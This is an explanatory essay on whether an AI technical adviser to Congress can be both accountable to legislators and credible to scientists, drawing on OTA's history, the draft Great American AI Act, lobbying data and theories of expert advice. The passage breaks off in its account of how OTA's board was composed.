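# Independent technical advice on AI for legislators: can one body be accountable to politicians and credible to scientists?

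## What do legislators and scientists each expect of a technical adviser?

A technical adviser to a legislature studies scientific and engineering questions so that elected members can decide what to do about them. The adviser may be a single scientist, a committee of volunteers or an agency with a permanent staff. In *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, Blair (2021) counts four such bodies that the US Congress has created over a century and a half: the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine; the Congressional Research Service; the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also audits federal spending; and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress closed in 1995.

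Legislators want an adviser who works on their questions, meets their deadlines and answers to them when the work is bad, while scientists want one whose findings don't depend on who funds the work. It is unclear whether one body can meet both sets of expectations.

### Who informs Congress about AI

Legislators are generalists by design. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Congress as a legislature of amateurs. He does not mean this as an insult, since a representative democracy needs members from many walks of life. Members' staff often have no more expertise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, hears from congressional aides whose only instruction is that their boss wants to do something on AI.

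An essay in The New Republic in autumn 2026 argued instead that Congress lacks the capacity to sort the claims that reach it and to tell which come from people without a stake. Nobody expects members to have farmed before they vote on agriculture, it argued, and plenty of experts already ask for meetings. Training courses can make members better informed, but they cannot sort the claims for them.

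On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities, and leading figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that nobody has to choose between speed and safety. All of these speakers had a commercial or political interest in whether AI development slows, including those who asked for restraint, because a rule that slows everybody may suit whoever is ahead.

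Members also had legislation to judge. On 4 June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft on which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), invited comments from experts and the public. Its safety rules concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out the main ones:

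- The strictest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
- A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.
- Licensed independent auditors check each large developer against its own safety plan every six months.
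- States lose the power to regulate how companies build models, for three years.

Each of these legal details depends on a technical judgement, such as whether a model's danger rises with its maker's revenue, or whether an audit every six months can keep up with models that change faster than that. The people who know most about these questions work for the companies that would have to pay for the audits.

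A group of House Democrats, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, declined to support the draft on the day it appeared (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). The sponsors then split most of it into 11 bills, which cleared committee in July but had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting that bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

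Meanwhile, lobbyists were trying to influence the same members. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 3,570 people who had lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020. Many of them lobby mainly on something else, so the figure is a poor measure of how much lobbying time goes to AI, but the search also misses filings with vaguer wording. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest.

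Lobbying spending has grown too. Lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. But the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which attributes the gap to different accounting methods. AI companies, executives and investors also gave over $180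 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Several of these counts come from organisations that campaign against corporate influence, and all of them measure how much lobbying takes place, not whether it works. POGO also acknowledges that some of the companies favour more oversight. But six large technology companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, another campaign group, while the GAO team that assesses technology for Congress has a little over 100 staff to cover every field from energy to medicine.

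### An adviser of one's own

Blair held a senior post at OTA and later one at the National Research Council. SpaceNews' *Creation of a New S&T Congressional Support Body Suggested* reports that he has compared Congress to a house buyer, who hears from the estate agent, the seller and friends but still needs to hire an inspector. The inspector is worth the fee only if he works for the buyer and reports rot in the beams even when the buyer loves the house.

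Executive governments have had technical advisers for longer than legislatures have. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* describes clear channels between scientists and the US executive branch, and an equal need for advice in Congress that is poorly met. Kosar points out that civil servants develop much of the policy in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. An agency head answers to a minister or a president, who can settle on one view of what the government wants. A legislature includes opposing parties, so its adviser has to serve people who will use the same document against each other and who may swap places after the next election.

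Congress needs experts who are independent of the executive because it often has to judge the executive's plans. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved to expand the use of lie detectors to find out who was leaking classified information. Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether the machines worked. OTA found that they could detect signs of stress but could not reliably distinguish deception from other causes of anxiety, and Congress imposed a moratorium, as The New Republic recounts.

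A similar problem arises with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025. A year later, it had no formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have provided that authorisation, with $100 million a year for three years. Legislators can read what the office publishes, but it works for the Commerce Department. Legislative support agencies such as GAO and the Congressional Research Service are non-partisan and work for the legislature, not the government of the day.

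Accountability, in this setting, is the power of legislators over their adviser. It works through four levers:

1. **Agenda.** Legislators decide which questions the adviser studies.
2. **Appointment and removal.** They choose the head of the body and can dismiss that person.
3. **Money.** They grant the budget, and can cut it.
4. **Duty to explain.** They can require the adviser to account for its methods, its findings and its conduct.

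Congress has only limited control over the National Academies, whose members elect their own leaders. Congress can order a study by law, but Blair (2006), in *Science and Technology Advice to Congress*, told the House Science Committee that only about 25 of the National Research Council's 200 or so reports a year began that way. Federal agencies paid for most of the studies through separate contracts, which often took another six to nine months after Congress had ordered a study. Each study committee had to respond to every comment from reviewers whose names it did not learn until publication, so it explained its work mostly to other scientists. Blair counted the Academies' independence among their strengths, but he also told the House committee that since OTA's closure Congress had lacked comprehensive analysis from "an organization directly accountable to Congress".

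### What the adviser produces

Legislators and scientists are both concerned here with the technology assessment, a study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, done to inform public decisions. R Street Institute's *Testimony concerning prospects for increasing scientific and technical expertise in Congress* finds both a wide and a narrow sense of the term in the 1972 law that created OTA. In the wide sense, an assessment traces a technology's side effects through society, across whatever disciplines they involve. In the narrow sense, it gives lawmakers what the law calls "competent, unbiased information" for the decision in front of them. In both senses, it is broader than a model evaluation, which tests an AI model for particular abilities, risks or behaviour. An evaluation might show that a model can write working attack code. An assessment would also examine who is exposed, what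 the defences cost and which laws might help.

An assessment can end in a recommendation or in a set of policy options, which describes the advantages and disadvantages of alternative courses of action without choosing among them. Blair explained the difference to the committee with the example of a large power cut. If Congress asks how to make the grid more reliable, a panel of engineers can study the question, agree on an answer and recommend it. Congress might instead ask about the future of the whole industry, where the options range from a centrally controlled national grid to full deregulation of the electricity market. Engineering evidence can inform that choice but can't settle it, because people weigh price, pollution and public control differently. A panel broad enough to represent all those views would probably never agree on a recommendation, but it can usefully work out the consequences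 of each option.

OTA worked in this second way. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add traceable chemical markers, called taggants, to commercial explosives. The manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and would not work. OTA found that they could help the police, but it also raised doubts about their safety and cost, and it set out Congress's options. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but The New Republic observes that legislators no longer had to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

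### Two sets of tests

Whether a technical study succeeds depends on who is judging it, and the judgements can be divided into credibility, legitimacy and salience. A study is credible if competent scientists believe that its findings follow from the evidence and not from what the people the advisory body answers to want. It is legitimate if those affected believe that the body produced it fairly and considered their views and interests. It is salient if it is useful for the decision at hand, which includes arriving in time.

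Suppose an adviser reports on the six-monthly audits in the draft Great American AI Act. The report is credible if security researchers accept its account of what an audit can detect. Its legitimacy depends on whether people such as developers and the state officials whose laws the bill would suspend believe the adviser weighed their evidence. It is salient only if it reaches the committee before the vote and addresses the audit interval the bill proposes.

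Blair gives a more detailed checklist of six criteria for advice to Congress. He groups the first three under "credible" and the other three under "suitable". The last column, added here, shows the audience best placed to judge each criterion.

| Criterion | Test of the advice | Who can best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Does it carry expert authority, and do people widely see that it does? | Scientists in the field |
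| Objective | Is it even-handed, with a record to show it? | Scientists, and the politicians who dislike the finding |
| Independent | Is it free of influence from vested interests? | Both audiences, with different interests in mind |
| Relevant | Does it bear on what Congress is working on? | Legislators |
| Useful | Does it help Congress to decide? | Legislators and their staff |
| Timely | Does it arrive before the decision? | Legislators |

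Blair drew up this list as a practitioner who had worked inside two of the four bodies he was comparing. It omits legitimacy, so a study could meet all six criteria without anyone having asked the people it affects. Blair's "credible" is also broader than credibility as defined above. *Effective science and technology assessment advice for congress* (Blair, 2021) ties it to the perspective of those who will use the advice, which in practice means members of Congress and their staff. They may rely on an office that specialists consider shallow, or disbelieve reports that specialists admire.

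Some of the criteria conflict because they require the same resources. Authoritative advice takes time, since it means recruiting busy experts who have no conflicts of interest and putting the draft through review. The average National Research Council study took 18 months when Blair testified, though a widely cited one on climate change took one month. A committee that votes in the spring may prefer a decent answer before the vote to an excellent one the following year.

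Legislators and scientists are most likely to misunderstand each other on the criterion of independence. A legislator who asks for independent advice usually means independent of the companies, the White House and the other party. A scientist will also mean independent of the legislators. Legislators control all four levers of accountability, and they have seats to defend and bills to pass, so the same control that assures them the adviser works for them can give a scientist reason to be suspicious.

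OTA is the main test case because it tried to satisfy both legislators and scientists. Congress created it in 1972, funded it from fiscal year 1974 and placed it under a board of senators and representatives with equal numbers from each party. By 1995 it had produced about 750 reports, on subjects about which scientists had strong opinions. OTA was what science policy scholars call a boundary organisation, a body that works between science and politics and answers to both.

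A technical adviser would have to satisfy both legislators and scientists over many years and several changes of majority. It can easily please the people who set it up, but this becomes harder when their opponents take over the budget. In January 2027 Democrats take control of both chambers from the Republicans, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau and colleagues, and an AI adviser created by the outgoing Congress would be facing that change within weeks. To satisfy legislators, the body would need members of both parties to keep asking it questions and funding its work, even after answers they disliked. To satisfy scientists, it would need good specialists to keep joining its staff, reviewing its drafts and accepting its findings, while knowing who controlled it.

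## Why would answering to politicians make an adviser less believable?

A scientist who reads an adviser's report can check its calculations but not whether a committee chair phoned the director to ask for a softer conclusion, and the adviser can't prove that no such call took place. So politicians' power to cut the adviser's budget or dismiss the director can damage trust in a report even if nobody has used it.

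Economists, political scientists and scholars of science have studied this problem, but they disagree about how serious it is and whether an adviser with several political masters is worse off than an adviser with one.

### The price of being useful

The distinction between credibility, legitimacy and salience comes from a group of researchers based largely at Harvard. For *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) reviewed earlier research, held workshops with scientists and officials, and compared cases from four fields: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that people tend to ignore advice that falls below some minimum on any one of the three qualities, however well it does on the other two. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues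 (2003) found that attempts to strengthen one quality normally weaken the others. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later study of how scientists warn of eruptions, the 2003 paper drew on more than 30 case studies.

When politicians help choose the questions, the answers are more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that the politicians chose the answers as well. Scientists who keep politicians at a distance avoid that suspicion, but they may spend two years on a question that no committee has asked. Inviting more groups to take part makes a study fairer, but it can also make the study useless to its original client.

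Among these cases, the closest to an adviser under political control is the scientific committee that assessed Canada's Atlantic fish stocks. In the late 1980s it was closely tied to the Department of Fisheries and Oceans, which managed the fishery. Its estimates of northern cod drew on the offshore fleet's catches, but it had no comparable way to use reports from inshore fishermen, who were seeing fewer fish. The stock then collapsed. Inshore fishermen already saw the department as politicised, and they came to see its scientists the same way. The department later let more people take part in the assessments, and early interviews suggested that this made them more believable as well as fairer. But the case doesn't show how much of the distrust came from the scientists' ties to the department and how much from the missing data, which would have been a serious fault in an independent body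 too.

Scientists in conventional plant breeding programmes made the opposite mistake when they kept farmers out of their trials to standardise the experiments. Other scientists could trust the results, but the crops often did not suit local conditions or taste the way farmers wanted, and some stored badly.

A water project in south-west Nebraska suggests that the trade-off between accountability and credibility is not fixed. Farmers and state managers wanted to know what would happen to the aquifer if they capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal hydrologists built a model to find out and had their work peer reviewed. The local manager who ran the process had to follow state regulations and answered to an elected board that could dismiss him. The scientists controlled the methods, but the people who would use the answers chose the questions. If that division carries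 over to legislatures, letting politicians set an adviser's agenda should reduce its credibility much less than letting them control its findings.

Cash and colleagues admit they found no formula for striking the balance. Their theory is also hard to disprove. The minimum levels vary from issue to issue and nobody measures them in advance, so a defender of the theory can always say that an ignored report fell short on something. Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016), in *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge*, measured the three qualities in research on the benefits people get from nature. Legitimacy was the strongest predictor of whether the research affected policy, and credibility was not a significant predictor. One possible reason is that nearly all of the research was credible enough for the differences not to matter. Another is that officials could not tell good science from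 bad. Either way, the approval of scientists is not enough to get advice used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) applies the same scheme to OTA and concludes that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

Most of this evidence comes from farming and the environment, but Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* covers Congress itself. Dye examined who testified at committee hearings from 1969 to 2021, and measured how new a subject was by comparing each hearing's summary with those of earlier hearings on the same policy area. Academics from research universities made up a larger share of the witnesses when the subject was new. As it became familiar, more of the witnesses came from think tanks, federal agencies and Congress's own analytical agencies.

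Dye argues that organisations which depend on politicians invest in subjects that politicians already care about. Academics earn promotion by impressing other academics, so some of them will have studied a problem years before it reaches a committee. His data record invitations, which are a rough guide to whom members believe, and academics appeared at only 21% of hearings. Still, the data suggest that accountability can do harm without slanting findings, because an adviser who works only on what legislators ask for will know little about what they have not yet thought to ask. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that tight congressional control had this effect on OTA, which became a source of information rather than the early-warning body some of its founders had in mind.

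### Why readers discount interested advice

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a more exact account of how information is lost when an adviser and a decision-maker have different aims. In its model, the adviser knows the facts and the decision-maker does not. The adviser faces no direct penalty for lying, and the decision-maker cannot check what the adviser says.

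Suppose a committee must decide how strictly to regulate a technology, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 1 (a ban). The best choice for the committee depends on how dangerous the technology is, which only the adviser knows. Before hearing any advice, the committee thinks every level is equally likely to be its best choice. The adviser wants rules that are stricter than the committee's best choice by an amount b, and the committee knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level that side wants.

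If an adviser wants the committee to act on a number higher than the true one, and the committee takes its reports at face value, the adviser will inflate them. If the committee expects this and subtracts the inflation, the adviser has a reason to add more. The committee therefore can't believe any exact figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can still communicate something, but only by reporting which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

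When b is 0.1, there can be two ranges, "low" up to 0.3 and "high" above it. The committee chooses the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true level is 0.25, the adviser would like the committee to choose 0.35. The only way to exaggerate is to say "high", but the committee would then choose 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so the adviser tells the truth. The boundary is at 0.3 because an adviser at that level would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices.

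By the same reasoning, each range is 4b wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. This total must be less than 1, the length of the scale, to leave room for the first range. The number of messages the committee can distinguish is therefore the largest N that meets this condition.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Ranges the committee can distinguish | Error removed, compared with no advice |
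|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0–0.25, 0.25–1 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | None |

The last column shows how much the committee's average squared error falls. With a bias of 0.25, the adviser would send the same message whatever the facts were, so the committee learns nothing. The figures are best cases, because a committee can always ignore its adviser, which then has no reason to say anything useful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem about ranges still holds.

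In this model, accountability makes an adviser more believable to whoever holds power. A committee that appoints its own adviser can choose someone who shares its aims, and the closer their aims are, the more information the adviser can credibly convey. Problems arise when someone else also has to rely on that adviser.

Suppose that two parties want levels of strictness that are 0.25 apart. An adviser who shares one party's aims can tell that party everything and the other nothing. A neutral adviser, midway between them, has a bias of 0.125 towards each and can send each of them one of two messages. If the parties hold power equally often, the partisan adviser removes 50% of the error on average and the neutral one removes 56%. The gain from neutrality is rather small. A party that was sure of always having its own adviser would do better with a partisan, but a party that doesn't know whether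 the next adviser will be its own or its opponents' has reason to prefer a neutral one.

That calculation assumes the adviser deals with each party privately. In a single public report, an exaggeration that moves the laxer party towards the rule the adviser wants also moves the stricter party further from it. These effects cancel out for an adviser who sits exactly midway between the parties and cares equally about how each responds, so both parties can believe an exact figure. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons described this kind of discipline in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). A partisan adviser who wrote for both parties at once would still be limited to two messages. No real adviser sits exactly midway, and parties disagree about more than one thing, but the result gives a legislature a good reason to insist that both parties receive the same document.

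The economist Thomas Gilligan and the political scientist Keith Krehbiel brought this approach to legislatures. In *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987), they argued that a chamber might give up its right to amend a committee's bill to encourage the committee to develop expertise. Developing expertise takes effort, and a committee is more likely to make that effort if it expects to get some of what it wants. The chamber accepts a slightly slanted law in return for a better-informed one. In a 1989 paper, they found that a committee with members on both sides of the chamber's position can convey more information than one whose members all lean the same way. Patashnik and Peck (2014), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?*, draw on Krehbiel's later work to explain that even members who care only about re-election want such information, because a law with unexpected effects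 can embarrass the people who voted for it.

The models so far let the adviser say anything. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with models, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. A sceptical reader who knows the adviser ran a test but sees no result will assume the result was bad for the adviser's case. An adviser with a mediocre result then does better to publish it than to let readers assume the worst. In the simplest version, this reasoning repeats until the adviser has disclosed everything and its bias no longer matters.

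Publishing data and sending drafts to rival experts move a report towards this second kind of model. These measures work best on claims others can replicate or inspect. They help less with a forecast nobody can check before the vote, and not at all with a study the adviser chose not to do, if no reader knows it was possible. Political control should therefore do the least damage to measurements and the most to judgements about the future, which are often what legislators need most.

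### One master or several

The political scientist Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that whether experts who enter politics end up taking sides depends on the institution they work for. Many scholars have assumed that they do. An agency with a single master benefits from showing loyalty, but one with many masters, drawn from both parties, cannot be loyal to all of them, because a report that pleases one committee may offend another that has a say over its budget. Its safest strategy is to be useful to all of them without taking sides.

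American history before OTA offers some support. According to Patashnik and Peck, the Bureau of the Budget, an executive agency, supplied analysis that both the president and Congress trusted in the 1940s and 1950s. Under Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, the presidency "captured" such agencies, and Congress stopped believing the Bureau's staff and built up agencies of its own. The staff could lose Congress's trust without becoming less honest, because they worked for a president who wanted more help with his programme.

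Legislators seem likely to discount experts who answer to their opponents. Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* describes research on committee witnesses that starts from this idea and predicts that committees will invite fewer federal agency officials when the president belongs to the other party.

Bimber's argument applies to OTA because its board and the committees it served all included members of both parties. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) summarise this line of scholarship in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. They write that OTA dealt with partisan differences inside each study and produced reports that either side could use for its own purposes. Its neutrality came more from its circumstances than from the character of its staff, so the same people could become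 partisan if one party gained sole control of their agenda and budget.

Neutrality also has drawbacks. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that OTA's caution left it with few enemies but no constituency to defend it. An adviser can avoid quarrels by avoiding contentious subjects, but Kunkle warned that an agency that stayed out of controversy risked becoming invisible.

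Scientists may instead complain that a report can be fair to both parties and still be wrong. If the evidence strongly favours one party's position, an adviser who says so will look partisan, but softening the conclusion would mislead everybody. Bimber's theory explains why an adviser would want both parties to see it as neutral, but gives no reason to expect accuracy when the findings are awkward for one of them. His evidence is also narrow, since he tested the theory on a single agency and compared it with three others that served the same Congress.

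### Answering to scientists as well

Like anyone who pays for work they don't understand, a politician who funds research can't easily tell whether the scientists were competent or worked hard. David Guston, who studies science policy, starts from this problem in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that American politicians once dealt with it mainly by trusting scientists, and later moved to what he calls "collaborative assurance", in which politicians and scientists both help show that the work is sound.

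In Guston's theory, a boundary organisation provides that assurance. It answers to both politics and science, involves people from each in its work, and produces things both can use, such as a forecast or a computer model. He argues that answering to opposing authorities makes it stable, whereas other theories of organisation would advise it to protect itself from outside authorities. If politicians push it too far, it risks losing the scientists it depends on, and if it drifts into pure research, it will lose the politicians.

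County agricultural advisers in the United States are a small example of advisers who answer to both an elected body and a scientific one. An elected local committee helps each adviser set priorities and can recommend hiring or dismissal, which gives the adviser a reason to pay attention to farmers. The state's agricultural college employs the adviser and holds them to the standards of its scientists.

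The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution from vehicles, shows both the strength of the idea and its drawback. In the late 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry did not believe each other's research. They agreed to pay equal shares, about $3 million each, for an institute that neither would run. The two sponsors approved appointments to its board, which then acted independently. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee of experts chose and oversaw the research. Another reviewed the results, and the institute published the second committee's criticisms with the researchers' report.

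In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. It recommended a better relationship with the sponsors and less insistence on balanced funding. The safeguards had produced work that scientists respected but that had lost some of its usefulness, much as Cash and colleagues would expect.

Guston and colleagues compare OTA's stability with that of a boundary organisation, but the parallel is loose because the two authorities are Democrats and Republicans in Bimber's account, and politicians and scientists in Guston's. An adviser can satisfy both parties and still have a poor reputation among specialists, because neither party has a particular interest in rigorous methods when a weaker study would serve it better. Bipartisan control may therefore protect an adviser from partisan pressure without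 making it more credible to scientists.

Politicians also have more power than scientists over a legislature's adviser. Members of Congress can abolish an agency. Scientists can refuse to work for it, decline to review its drafts or criticise its reports in public, but these sanctions take years to have an effect. The Health Effects Institute's two sponsors could each have withdrawn half of its money, but scientists have no similar power over a legislature's adviser unless its founders write some protection for them into its rules.

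Guston and colleagues described their workshop as a check on whether the idea was plausible, not a formal test. Miller (2001), in *Hybrid Management*, links the theory to the long stability of scientific and political institutions in the United States. An organisation kept stable by two authorities may be much less stable when one is changing quickly or the two have stopped dealing with each other. The best arrangement also seems to depend on the task. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, studied programmes in natural resource management and called for different kinds of support for different forms of boundary work.

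### Judgements that peer review cannot remove

Bimber's theory and the economists' both assume there is a finding for a neutral adviser to report. Richard Sclove, a campaigner for public participation in technology policy, attacked that assumption in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). He argued that OTA's reputation for objectivity helped to hide the value judgements in any assessment. Somebody has to decide which effects to study, whose losses to count and how far ahead to look, and experts tend to make these choices without announcing them. Sclove wanted ordinary citizens to take part.

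The draft Great American AI Act, for example, defines catastrophic risk in a way that leaves out lost jobs and mass surveillance. An adviser asked whether six-monthly audits would control catastrophic risks could accept that definition and write a careful study of audits. Another might point out the omissions and study those too. Both reports could be accurate. Peer reviewers would find it hard to say which was better, and if they all came from the same field, they might not notice that each adviser had chosen whether to accept the definition.

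In the Canadian cod assessments, too, the decision to rely on offshore catches looked technical, but it determined which fishermen the government listened to.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, reached a related conclusion in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of the scientists who advise American regulators. Scientists protect their authority by drawing a line between science and policy, and they negotiate with officials over where that line falls as they go along. Guston and colleagues read her work as evidence that blurring the line can produce better policy than trying to keep the two apart, but they concede that nobody knows how much blurring is helpful and how much is destructive.

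If Sclove and Jasanoff are right, the usual worry about political control is partly misplaced. When a study depends on whose losses to count, an elected member has a better claim to make that choice than a research director. Legislators who set the scope of a study in public are doing their job. The danger is that they will go on to decide questions that should be settled by evidence.

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, offers a practical reply in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He contrasts the honest broker with the issue advocate, who uses science to argue for a particular policy, and he is especially critical of scientists who do this while claiming to discuss only the facts. An honest broker sets out policy options, much as OTA did, and leaves the decision to those with the authority to make it. An adviser with values of their own can still do this, as long as the report doesn't narrow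 the choices to the one they prefer.

Pielke's reply does not fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide which options to list. If no member of the panel considers an option realistic, it will be left out, and readers may never learn that it existed. It is more likely to be included if the panel's members disagree with one another or if outsiders can object to a draft. But the objection does not apply equally to every question. Whether a lie detector can distinguish deception from ordinary anxiety is a factual question, and the answer does not depend on who frames it. Congress makes a value judgment when it decides how many innocent employees it would accept losing to catch one leaker.

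### What the theories predict

Each theory leads to different expectations about the advisory bodies that legislatures have set up.

| Theory | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs (Cash and colleagues) | Bodies that work closely with legislators get more use and more suspicion from outsiders; bodies that gain distance lose relevance | A body that becomes more useful and more trusted at once, while legislators also influence its findings |
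| Strategic communication (Sobel and Crawford) | Members discount an adviser close to the other party, most of all on claims that they cannot check | Members of both parties relying on the forecasts of an adviser with known partisan aims |
| Many masters (Bimber) | Advisers under equal control by both parties stay neutral, and become partisan if one party takes over | An adviser with a single political master that both parties trust through several changes of power |
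| Double accountability (Guston) | Bodies last longest when politicians and scientists can each hold them to account | A body with strong ties to both that fails anyway, or one that lasts while ignoring either |
| Hidden values (Sclove, Jasanoff) | Critics attack the scope of a report and what it left out, even when they accept its facts | Disputes that end once independent experts confirm the facts |

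Bimber and Guston would both expect an agency with a bipartisan board and strong links to outside experts to do well, so its success would not show which of them is right. An agency with the same board but no obligations to scientists would be a better test. Bimber's theory implies that this agency would stay neutral between the parties, while Guston's implies that specialists would gradually stop working for it and believing its reports.

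## How was the Office of Technology Assessment built to satisfy both?

The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Democrats and Republicans equal control over it, but gave scientists little formal power. Most of the safeguards scientists would care about, such as panels of experts with opposing views and outside review of drafts, came from OTA's own practices.

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* declared that Congress needed "competent, unbiased information" about the effects of technology. When the House debated the bill, the Ohio Republican Charles Mosher, one of its main supporters, promised that OTA would "solely be a servant of the Congress", according to Kunkle. OTA could be both unbiased and a servant of Congress as long as Congress chose the questions and did not influence the answers. But no clause in the Act protected the answers, and the politicians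 who oversaw OTA could legally dismiss its director over a finding they disliked.

### Early warning and a match for the executive

Congress first wanted its own experts. After President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the moon, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics had to judge far larger programmes than before. Its chairman, George Miller, complained that members were not scientists and had to take a lot on faith. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska proposed a science office for Congress. He pointed out that committees often took advice on a programme from the scientists who had thought it up and would spend the money if Congress approved it. His bill never reached the Senate floor.

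A second purpose, early warning, came from a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a history of the law by Hahn and Chalk (1972) for the Congressional Research Service, credits the subcommittee's 1966 report with the first use of the term "technology assessment". The 1966 report cited harms such as toxic pesticides, radioactive waste and electronic snooping, and concluded that Congress needed early warning of both the good and the bad effects of new technology.

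The two purposes suit different kinds of adviser. Early warning requires people who can raise subjects no committee has thought of yet, but to match the executive's expertise, a committee needs advisers who will answer its question before agency officials next testify.

The idea of early warning also met opposition. In 1970 the economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that nobody could work out all the effects of a technology, even with hindsight, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Other critics spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that he wanted to inform Congress, not to regulate inventions, and he and his allies began to emphasize more Congress's need for advice from outside the executive branch. Kunkle considers that need the most important reason for OTA's creation. But the Act still defined OTA's "basic function" as providing early indications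 of good and bad effects, so a director who took that definition literally could claim more freedom than many members had intended.

### From a board of experts to a board of politicians

Daddario's first bill, in 1967, would have put five members of the public in charge, all appointed by the president. The number of public members rose to seven in the bill of April 1970, then fell until none remained. The figures below come from the bills collected in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the law's history.

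| Version | Members of the public | Members of Congress | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bill, 1967 | 5 | 0 | None |
| April 1970 | 7 | 4 | Heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service |
| July 1970 | 6 | 4 | The same two, plus OTA's director |
| Bill that reached the House floor, 1972 | 4 | 4 | The same three |
| Bill that the House passed, February 1972 | 0 | 10 | None |
| Final Act, October 1972 | 0 | 12 | OTA's director, without a vote |

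From 1970 the bills reserved the public seats on the board for people who were eminent in science or engineering, had run technical programmes, or had contributed to education or public life. The House science committee wanted public members because few members of Congress were scientists. In 1970 Elmer Staats, who headed GAO, went further and recommended that a public member chair the board.

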